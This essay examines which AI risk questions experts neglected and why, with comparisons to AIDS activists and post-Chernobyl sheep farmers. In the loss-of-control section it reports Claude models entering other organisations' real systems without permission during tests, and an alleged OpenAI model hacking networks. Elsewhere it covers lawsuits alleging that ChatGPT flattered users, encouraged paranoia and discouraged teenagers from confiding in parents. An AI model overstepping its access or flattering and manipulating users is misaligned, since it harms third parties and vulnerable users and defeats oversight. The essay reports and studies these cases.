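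Taken at face value, these ratings support the mundane explanation that research with people is slow and expensive. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work reliably gives a result.

But a shortage of time, money or access to participants cannot explain why sociotechnical researchers studied people far more often than technical researchers did. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how much these shortages held them back. Training is a more plausible explanation. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to carry out such studies at 1.9, and sociotechnical researchers rated it at 0.87. Someone who has never designed an interview study will need more time to do one, so some of the reported lack of time may be a lack of training.

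Some doubts about method are also reasonable. A policy manager at a non-profit, who wanted more evidence about people, called existing trials of how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". A reviewer who rejects a badly controlled study is doing the job properly, even if this keeps a subject out of the literature.

The interviews show clearer signs of gatekeeping than the ratings do. A student in a theoretical research group avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would think "I am just here because I'm a woman" and that she was doing "'woman' research". Respondents put off in this way might not rate career worries highly if they had long since chosen a different kind of project, and people who had left the field were not among the respondents.

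What looks like a shortage of money or data can also be the result of gatekeeping. Bo and colleagues point to two large grant programmes, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose calls concentrated on technical work. They think this wording discourages researchers from proposing human studies. A researcher who then has no money for interviews will truthfully tick "lack of funding". Similarly, Strauss and colleagues want companies to share conversation records, which outsiders lack because the companies have decided not to release them. However, one interviewee who reviews grants had seen funders begin to include sociotechnical research, so funding priorities may be changing.

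The survey therefore supports the view that limited resources are the main reason researchers in general study people less than they might, and that training explains much of the difference between disciplines. It is still unclear how much gatekeeping contributes to the shortage of money. A funder could find out by offering randomly chosen technical research groups enough money and staff time for a study with human participants, along with help from someone who knows how to run one. If most of the groups accepted and asked new questions, resources and training had been holding them back. If they asked to spend the money on another benchmark, the reason would be what they and their colleagues consider worth doing.

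## Who raised which AI risk questions, and when

Documents from the time show who raised a question and how the experts answered, while a survey records what researchers say today about their choices. Four questions about AI have a long enough written record to compare: whether capable systems could escape human control, whether systems in use discriminate, whether conversational programs can harm people who confide in them, and whether anyone should build the most advanced systems at all. The four-part test for omitted questions applies to each.

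### Losing control of AI

The earliest warnings came from people with excellent credentials. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, wrote in *Science* that people might be unable to stop a fast machine once they had started it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Four months later Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play draughts, published what he called a refutation in the same journal, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer.

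In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He found it curious that, outside science fiction, people so seldom discussed keeping such a machine under control. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes the passage.

Neither Wiener nor Good started a research field on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, did much more to start one through the Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk that one would cause a catastrophe.

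In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the prominent researchers Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Andrew Ng. They corresponded for several months and met in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

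Horvitz and Selman associate the worry with lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, and do not mention Wiener or Good. They give no argument or probability for the panel's conclusion. Selman, the co-chair, was franker in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, where he recalls that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist. The suspicion lasted a long time. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that it resembled what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

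This is good evidence of expert enclosure, but the experts also had a reason to be sceptical. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Still, slow progress in 2009 was a poor reason for a panel on the *long-term* future to feel reassured. The panel also discussed the danger and recommended research on verifying how complex systems might behave. According to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

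AI researchers' private opinions may also have been less dismissive than their public ones. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, so people who already cared about the subject may have been overrepresented.

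The question of control mattered, and people had been able to ask it since at least 1960, but academic AI researchers hardly pursued it before about 2014, so it nearly passes the whole test. Only the cause remains in doubt, because a reasonable but mistaken judgement about the technology would have led to much the same neglect as snobbery about who was giving the warnings.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' real systems without permission during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

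Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states alleges that an experimental OpenAI model gained access to several networks in July 2026, ending with the hack of Hugging Face.

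None of this amounts to the large-scale loss of control that the AAAI panel doubted. Anthropic's incidents also began with a human mistake, in tests that ran without the usual safeguards. But capable systems took harmful actions their makers had not wanted, which fits Wiener's account better than Samuel's.

### Discrimination by systems in use

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT when software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In February 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published an audit called *Gender Shades*. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each by gender and skin type. They used the photographs to test three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from an image, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii.

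IBM's program was right about 87.9 per cent of the photographs, but it was far less reliable for some groups than for others:

| Group | Share of photographs | IBM's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate, 12.1 per cent, is the average of the four groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs. If the collection had instead contained 5 per cent darker-skinned women, 15 per cent darker-skinned men, 20 per cent lighter-skinned women and 60 per cent lighter-skinned men, the same program's error rate would have been about 5 per cent. A developer who looked only at that average would have had little reason to investigate further.

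Specialists had already asked about such differences. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems in 1996. In 2012 Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of whom worked for the FBI, reported that face-recognition programs were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at gender and skin type together, tested commercial products, and named the companies that sold them.

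The audit soon led to improvements. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated it in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17 per cent for IBM and from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft. Amazon, which the original audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 per cent for the same group. Its executives objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising a face. Dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, publicly sided with the auditors.

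In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face-recognition programs. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The results addressed part of Amazon's objection, although Amazon had not submitted its own program. The following month, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a program wrongly matched his photograph.

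AI safety researchers at first left discrimination largely to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions fairness as a related problem that other people were working on. Leaving it to them was sensible if they had the means to do the work. Krueger recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that racial and gender bias later became major targets of early safety work on language models.

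Gebru faced gatekeeping from her employer, Google, where she helped lead a team on AI ethics. In late 2020, managers there asked her either to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or to remove the names of Google's employees from it. She says Google then fired her, while Google described her departure as a resignation. The dispute had made the paper famous by the time it came out in March 2021.

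Computer scientists had been studying discrimination for two decades before *Gender Shades*, so the field as a whole had not overlooked the question. The companies it audited are easier to fault. Two researchers ran the audit using photographs of politicians, so the companies could have run a similar one, and the speed of their later improvements suggests that cost was not the obstacle. They had apparently settled for an average accuracy that was good enough to sell the product, and jargon does not explain that failure.

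### Confiding in a chatbot

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of his program ELIZA in January 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief exposure to ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was also troubled that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs.

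John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book the same year and called it moralistic and incoherent. He thought that using a computer as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was capable of it. Weizenbaum had the credentials to raise the question, as a professor at one of the world's leading centres of AI research. McCarthy understood the question and answered it differently, but neither man had measured how the programs affected people.

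The AAAI panel that played down loss of control was more open to this concern. Horvitz and Selman describe its 2009 discussion of systems that "appear to care and nurture" without having such feelings. The panel's members wanted psychologists, ethicists and lawyers to help investigate. They also considered who should be liable for costly behaviour that nobody had foreseen, a question close to the one Allan Brooks asked 16 years later.

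AI companies took longer to study the effect on their own users:

- In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind included in a catalogue of risks the possibility that people would treat a language model as human and rely on it too much.
- In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported tests of sycophancy that checked whether models repeated a user's opinions back to them.
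- On 8 August 2024 the company published OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which has a section on emotional reliance. According to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024), early testers had used language that "might indicate forming connections with the model".
- In March 2025 OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may simply have chosen to use it more.
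- In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

In the public record, more than three years passed between DeepMind's catalogue and the OpenAI and MIT trial, and ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people in that time. The companies may have run earlier tests that they did not publish.

Bo and colleagues point to a recent increase in large experiments on sycophancy and emotional reliance. In one, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted that model more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to correct the flattery.

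State governments have approached AI risk through consumer protection law, where the main issue is whether a company misled or unfairly harmed its customers. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced the first such case on 1 June. Eight more states sued separately on 14 October. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told it. OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for young users and wants industry-wide rules.

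No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Florida's allegation that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings bears directly on gatekeeping. If the evidence supports it, people inside the company had raised the question and their managers had kept it from going further. The lawsuits could also bring out internal documents showing when the company began to measure the harm.

For now, the charge of omission is plausible only for a short period. Weizenbaum had already raised this important question, and by 2022 the companies had the users and money to study it. The trial OpenAI eventually ran with MIT was not especially difficult. But commercial haste, or technical researchers' habit of testing models instead of people, could have caused the delay just as easily as anyone's refusal to listen.

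### Whether to build the most advanced systems

Cohn remarked that nuclear strategists debated which weapons were good or bad but not whether to have them. Critics have similarly complained that AI safety researchers have asked how to build powerful systems safely and assumed that they would be built.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in an April 2000 essay for *Wired* that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky founded his institute that year with nearly the opposite aim, to hasten the arrival of superintelligent AI. He soon came to see such AI as dangerous, but for many years the institute responded by trying to work out how to build a safe one. Other people who feared the technology helped found the companies that now lead its development.

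In December 2022 Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, in which she observed that people who expected a catastrophe from AI had given little serious thought to slowing AI down. Some thought that governments could never coordinate, that less careful developers would take the lead, or that the proposal would turn AI researchers against them. By 2022, then, the community that academics had dismissed as fringe was also treating some proposals as not worth discussing.

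In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut the work down.

AI researchers have been more divided about the pace of progress than the public. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, about a third thought slower progress would be better for humanity, while slightly more preferred faster progress. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent agreed with the view in the title, and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans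 (54 per cent) chose "too fast".

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 63 per cent, for February. Pew also offered the answer "not sure", and 16 per cent chose it.

Part of the gap between researchers and the public could be due to the three years between the surveys, when AI advanced a great deal. The polls also asked about speed, and someone who wants slower progress may still want the technology. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while about half say the same of promoting innovation. The polls show strong support for restraint but not how many people would support a ban.

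Two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a ban on superintelligent AI on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligent system and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass, but that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed it.

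The public would still have to rely on experts under a ban. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Somebody has to decide how broad the range must be and which modifications are easy. Sanders and Casar would give the agency an advisory board of AI experts, so specialists would probably have a large say in what the law prohibited.

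People inside the companies are now asking the question too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. She reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that some people think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Her sources are anonymous and she does not say what share of the staff agree with them, but their objections are the kind that Cohn seldom heard from strategists.

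OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic argued in its reply that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". On that view, the decision about safety comes at training rather than at release.

The question that the AI safety community itself most likely omitted, from roughly 2000 to 2022, is therefore whether to build advanced AI. The question was important, Joy had asked it in a widely read magazine, and Grace's account suggests that few people pursued it. Gatekeeping probably contributed, since people who hoped to work with AI researchers had a reason not to propose something that would offend them. But many also thought a slowdown was impossible. They may have been right, since companies have kept building more powerful systems after the 2023 letter and Congress has not passed a ban.

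### The danger of choosing cases afterwards

All four questions are prominent today, so this selection makes the experts who neglected them look worse than a fairer one would. Joy's essay also warned about tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the natural world, which nobody has built. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, who had popularised that fear in the 1980s, argued that manufacturers would have no need for such machines. Chemists were sceptical of the danger, and few people now accuse them of gatekeeping for it. The AAAI panel also rejected forecasts of an imminent technological utopia, and critics rarely fault it for that.

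Judging experts only by their response to warnings that turned out to be correct can be misleading. Suppose outsiders raise 100 warnings, ten of which turn out to be correct, and experts dismiss five of the correct ones and 85 of the others. Looking only at the correct warnings, the experts dismissed half. But only five of their 90 dismissals, or about 6 per cent, were mistakes. Those five mistakes could still matter more than the 85 correct dismissals if one of them concerned a catastrophe.

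How slow the experts seem also depends on the starting date. The trial by OpenAI and MIT came 49 years after Weizenbaum's book, but few programs could hold a long, fluent conversation before about 2020, and counting from then, the delay was about five years. By the same reasoning, researchers in 1960 couldn't be expected to run experiments on controlling AI, but they could be expected to think about the problem.

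A fairer study would start with risks recorded before the outcomes were known. Researchers could collect every AI risk mentioned in a set of magazines, conference papers and web forums from 2009, and record who raised each one and how specialists replied. Judges who did not know the speakers' credentials could then assess the arguments. If specialists had dismissed equally good arguments more often when people without degrees made them, that would be evidence of enclosure, regardless of which warnings later came true.

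## Outsiders who learned the experts' language

Cohn describes a dilemma in which outsiders must either learn the experts' language and be changed by it or go unheard. The evidence for this comes mostly from her own experience and Larkin's. American AIDS activists and the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, provide a better test. Both groups wanted something specific from scientists and had a great deal to lose if they did not get it.

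### AIDS activists learn the science

In the late 1980s AZT was the only approved drug that attacked HIV, and it had serious side effects. For many patients, the main hope of getting a newer drug was to join a clinical trial. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how members of the protest group ACT UP and similar organisations taught themselves enough medicine to argue with the researchers who ran these trials. Most of the leading activists had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug and read it about ten times before it made sense.

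Learning the language got researchers to listen to them. Lein went to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers tended to dismiss her until she spoke. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to researchers, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

Cohn had noticed a similar change when she began to use the strategists' terms. But the activists had two advantages she lacked. They could bring more than a thousand demonstrators to a government agency's headquarters, as they did in 1988 and 1990, and researchers needed patients to enroll in a trial and follow its rules in order to complete it.

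### Eligibility, placebos and outcomes

Researchers wanted trial patients to be as alike as possible, so that any difference in their health would be due to the drug. They often excluded people who had taken other medicines or had unusual laboratory results. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from a viral infection, could not join a trial of one drug because he had already tried another. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) reports that one New York site screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found three eligible.

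The activists argued that these rules were unfair and made for poor science, because doctors would give the drugs to patients who took several medicines at once. Some government statisticians agreed. One of them, Susan Ellenberg, picked up ACT UP's research proposals at a conference in 1989, found many of them sensible, and invited activists to join her working group. In October 1990 a group of prominent statisticians wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that trials should have looser entry rules and that patients should help to plan them.

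Experts had argued about this for years. A Yale professor had made the case for messier, more realistic trials in 1983, and cancer researchers already used broader entry rules. The activists strengthened one side of an existing dispute, which is probably easier than starting one. Harrington, who wanted patients' questions to count, came closer to changing the agenda when he told a conference on trial methods that experts usually discussed how to answer their questions and neglected how they chose them.

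On placebos, the activists changed their minds. In 1988 an ACT UP handbook called it unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. A few years later, nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective treatment existed. Cohn might have attributed this change to learning the experts' language. But she had lost sight of her own questions without being given a reason to drop them, whereas the activists had also heard a good argument. The main alternative to placebos was to compare people taking a new drug with earlier patients. Because AIDS care was improving quickly, the new patients might have done better even if the drug was useless.

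The activists' effect on how researchers measured success is harder to judge. To show that an AIDS drug worked, a trial normally had to continue until enough patients had died or developed serious infections. Many activists wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, to accept a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes, as an earlier sign. The FDA's advisers agreed in 1991, and the agency soon approved the drugs ddI and then ddC, partly on that basis.

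Later results supported the decision on ddI. But CD4 counts, the measure outsiders had helped get accepted as evidence, could mislead. In 1993 the European Concorde trial of AZT, with 1,749 participants who had no symptoms at the start, reported that taking the drug immediately raised CD4 counts without helping people live longer. After three years, 92 per cent of those who started at once were alive, against 93 per cent of those who waited.

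### Lay experts and everyone else

After activists campaigned for a year, the government's AIDS trial network gave 22 community representatives seats on its committees. By then the activists who understood the science were growing apart from those who did not. One member of ACT UP in New York remembered a core group tossing acronyms at each other while 20 or 30 people sat silently at the back. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz called the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists.

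Some of the lay experts became gatekeepers, and Larkin later felt she was becoming one too. Jason Heyman, who wanted to discuss alternative treatments at a national meeting, recalled that a prominent activist told him to leave the room. "They were a wall" between other activists and the establishment, he said. In New York, women who had needed a sit-in to get a meeting with officials discovered that the men on the treatment committee were socialising with officials. The women proposed a six-month halt to all meetings with officials, and the core of the treatment committee left to form its own organisation. Chapters in San Francisco, Chicago and Portland also split.

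Technical language was only one cause, as the activists also disagreed about race, sex and priorities. Some wanted to discuss who would pay for health care, which was outside the trial committees' responsibilities. Epstein found little or no evidence that the insiders had been co-opted in any fundamental way, although they had become more committed to controlled trials and conventional drugs. The leaders were mostly white, well-educated, middle-class men, and they could build on an existing gay rights movement. Outsiders without those advantages might gain less from learning the same amount of science.

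### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The Cumbrian farmers had few such advantages. In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills where they grazed their sheep. The British government first said there would be no effects. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, expecting the ban to last three weeks. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions six years later, when the sociologist Brian Wynne published his interviews with the farmers.

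Wynne explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that government scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium remains mobile. The contamination persisted because the caesium passed from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs.

The farmers' special knowledge was about sheep and grazing. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium, scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. The farmers knew the valleys had so little grass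 that the animals would strip it bare within days and damage the next year's breeding.

Wynne does not suggest that the farmers understood how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told him that they had known and had warned the government, but that a physicist's way of thinking dominated its advisory system, which ignored them. If so, even people who were fluent in scientific language could be ignored.

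In Wynne's account, the scientists failed to recognise the farmers' knowledge as knowledge. Farmers passed it on by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and it varied from farm to farm, while the scientists expected written, standardised statements that held everywhere. Many farmers also suspected that Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957, had contaminated the hills long before Chernobyl, but they would not say so to reporters because they had relatives and neighbours who worked there.

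The farmers asked the agriculture ministry for measurements of the high ground from before 1986. The ministry first referred them to a document with only later data, then to figures with earlier readings from the coastal lowlands but none from the hilltops. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' question about what was on the hills before Chernobyl is a good candidate for an omitted question. They asked it in plain English, so jargon cannot explain why nobody answered it.

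Wynne interprets the dispute as two groups defending their social identities. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* is sceptical of this interpretation. A simpler explanation is that the farmers had no leverage over the officials. AIDS patients could refuse to join a trial, but the farmers needed the government's permission to sell their sheep.

### Passing as a physicist

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, call much of what Harrington and Lein acquired "interactional expertise", which is fluency in a specialty's language, gained by conversation, without the ability to do its research. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues point out that peer reviewers, members of review committees and specialist journalists also depend on it. A field that listened only to people who could do its research would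 therefore have to dismiss some of its own gatekeepers.

An imitation game, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, can test whether an outsider has learned the experts' language. A judge with the expertise questions another expert and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Collins played the pretender himself in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). He had spent years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, but he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. He and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists read the answers. Seven of the nine could not tell which answers were his, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

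He took a more elaborate test in 2015. A physicist wrote eight new questions, and markers gave each answer up to four points without knowing who had written it:

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists (out of 32) | Marks from social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
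| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins did almost as well as the specialists and far better than scientists who worked down the corridor from them. Markers who were new to the subject could hardly tell the participants apart. The test was small and Collins organised it himself, but it suggests that interactional expertise is real and that a general scientific education does not provide it.

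This fluency also fades. By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and he marked some of the physicists' answers as wrong because he had not noticed that their understanding had changed. He found it harder still to know whom to take seriously. An outsider can learn technical terms from a glossary, but learning which papers the experts ignore takes years in their company. In 1996 Collins asked around about a new paper by Joseph Weber, who had lost his credibility over earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, and discovered that nobody else had read it.

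The imitation game is a limited test of whether outsiders can widen an agenda, because an insider writes the questions. Collins did well by giving the answers a physicist would have given. An outsider who thought the physicists were asking the wrong questions would get no credit for it.

### Who should count as an expert?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans argued that sociologists had shown why certified scientists should not settle technical disputes alone, but had not said where participation should stop. They proposed leaving technical questions to people with relevant expertise, certified or not, and political questions to everyone. They considered "lay expertise" a contradiction in terms and preferred to call people like the farmers "experience-based experts". Under their rule, the farmers would have helped design the bentonite experiment, but the general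 public would not have had a say in technical questions such as how caesium behaves in peat.

The 2015 test gives some support to this limit. If most people cannot tell a specialist's answer from a well-informed amateur's, a public vote on a technical matter may favor whoever sounds most confident.

Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that experts also decide what the question is. Before anyone in Cumbria calculated how long the caesium would last, somebody had decided to treat that as the issue rather than Sellafield's record. Choosing participants for their ability to answer a question does not change that earlier decision.

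Collins and Evans could answer that choosing the question is a political matter, on which everyone should have a say. That would reconcile much of the two positions, since everyone can debate what to ask even if a smaller group debates the answer. But the wider debate has to happen before the technical work begins, and people may need technical knowledge to see that there is anything to debate. Sutton learned what the entry rules meant when they excluded him. Other patients could object to the rules in advance only because activists had read the trial plans.

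By Collins and Evans's standard, Allan Brooks and the other members of his support group are probably experience-based experts on what weeks of flattery by a chatbot can do to a person, though not on how to train a chatbot. By Wynne's argument, they should also have a say in what the company investigates.

### Asking the public about chatbots

AI companies have made some attempts to consult people outside the field. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, on a "constitution" for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles used to train it. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how about 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to vote on other people's proposed rules and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

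The organisers chose the question, which was what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants had real freedom to add ideas in response, but the organisers removed statements they considered irrelevant or unworkable, and built the constitution from those with broad support across the different groups of voters. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it tends to filter out unfamiliar concerns held by a minority.

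About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. Anthropic trained a small model on each version, and the one trained on the public's principles did about as well as the other on language and math tests and showed less social bias. The clearest effect on a commercial product came in March 2024, when Anthropic said it had added one principle, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models as a result of this research.

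OpenAI ran a larger consultation on its existing rules and published the results as *Collective alignment* in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible chatbot replies to sensitive requests and explain their choices. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and held back others. It also released the data so other researchers could check its conclusions.

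This is better documentation than most companies provide, and the participants' preferences led to changes in a document that OpenAI uses. However, OpenAI chose the requests and wrote the rules under discussion. Participants could give their own reasons for preferring one reply to another, but they had no obvious way to raise their own questions, such as what the company owes a user whom its chatbot has harmed.

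Both exercises were about how a chatbot should behave once a company had built it, so neither could have led to a decision based on the common opinion that AI is developing too fast.

### When outsiders change the question

The AIDS activists had the most influence of the outsiders in these cases, and they were the only ones whose cooperation the experts needed. Their fluency let them use that power to make precise demands, such as dropping a particular entry rule. They also found allies among the statisticians and eventually gained seats on the committees that decided which trials to run. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these factors contributed. But the farmers had no power over the officials, who ignored their relevant knowledge.

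Participants in the two AI consultations had less power than the patients. If they had walked out, the companies could have recruited others, and no rule required either company to adopt their proposals. A lawsuit like Brooks's may come closer to the patients' power to withhold cooperation, since a court can make a company hand over documents and change its conduct.

A company or government institute that wanted outsiders to affect its agenda could give a panel the right to choose some of the questions its safety tests must answer. People who had been harmed could choose some of the panel's members, and the panel could employ its own technical advisers. The panel would need to meet before the tests were designed, and the company or institute would need to publish its reason each time it refused a request from the panel.

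Such a panel would still face a version of Cohn's dilemma. Members who stayed for years would become fluent and might become gatekeepers themselves, as some of the AIDS activists did. Members who were replaced every few months would keep an outsider's view but never learn enough to know which rule to challenge. Staggered terms would help, as would requiring members to report back in plain language to the people who chose them.
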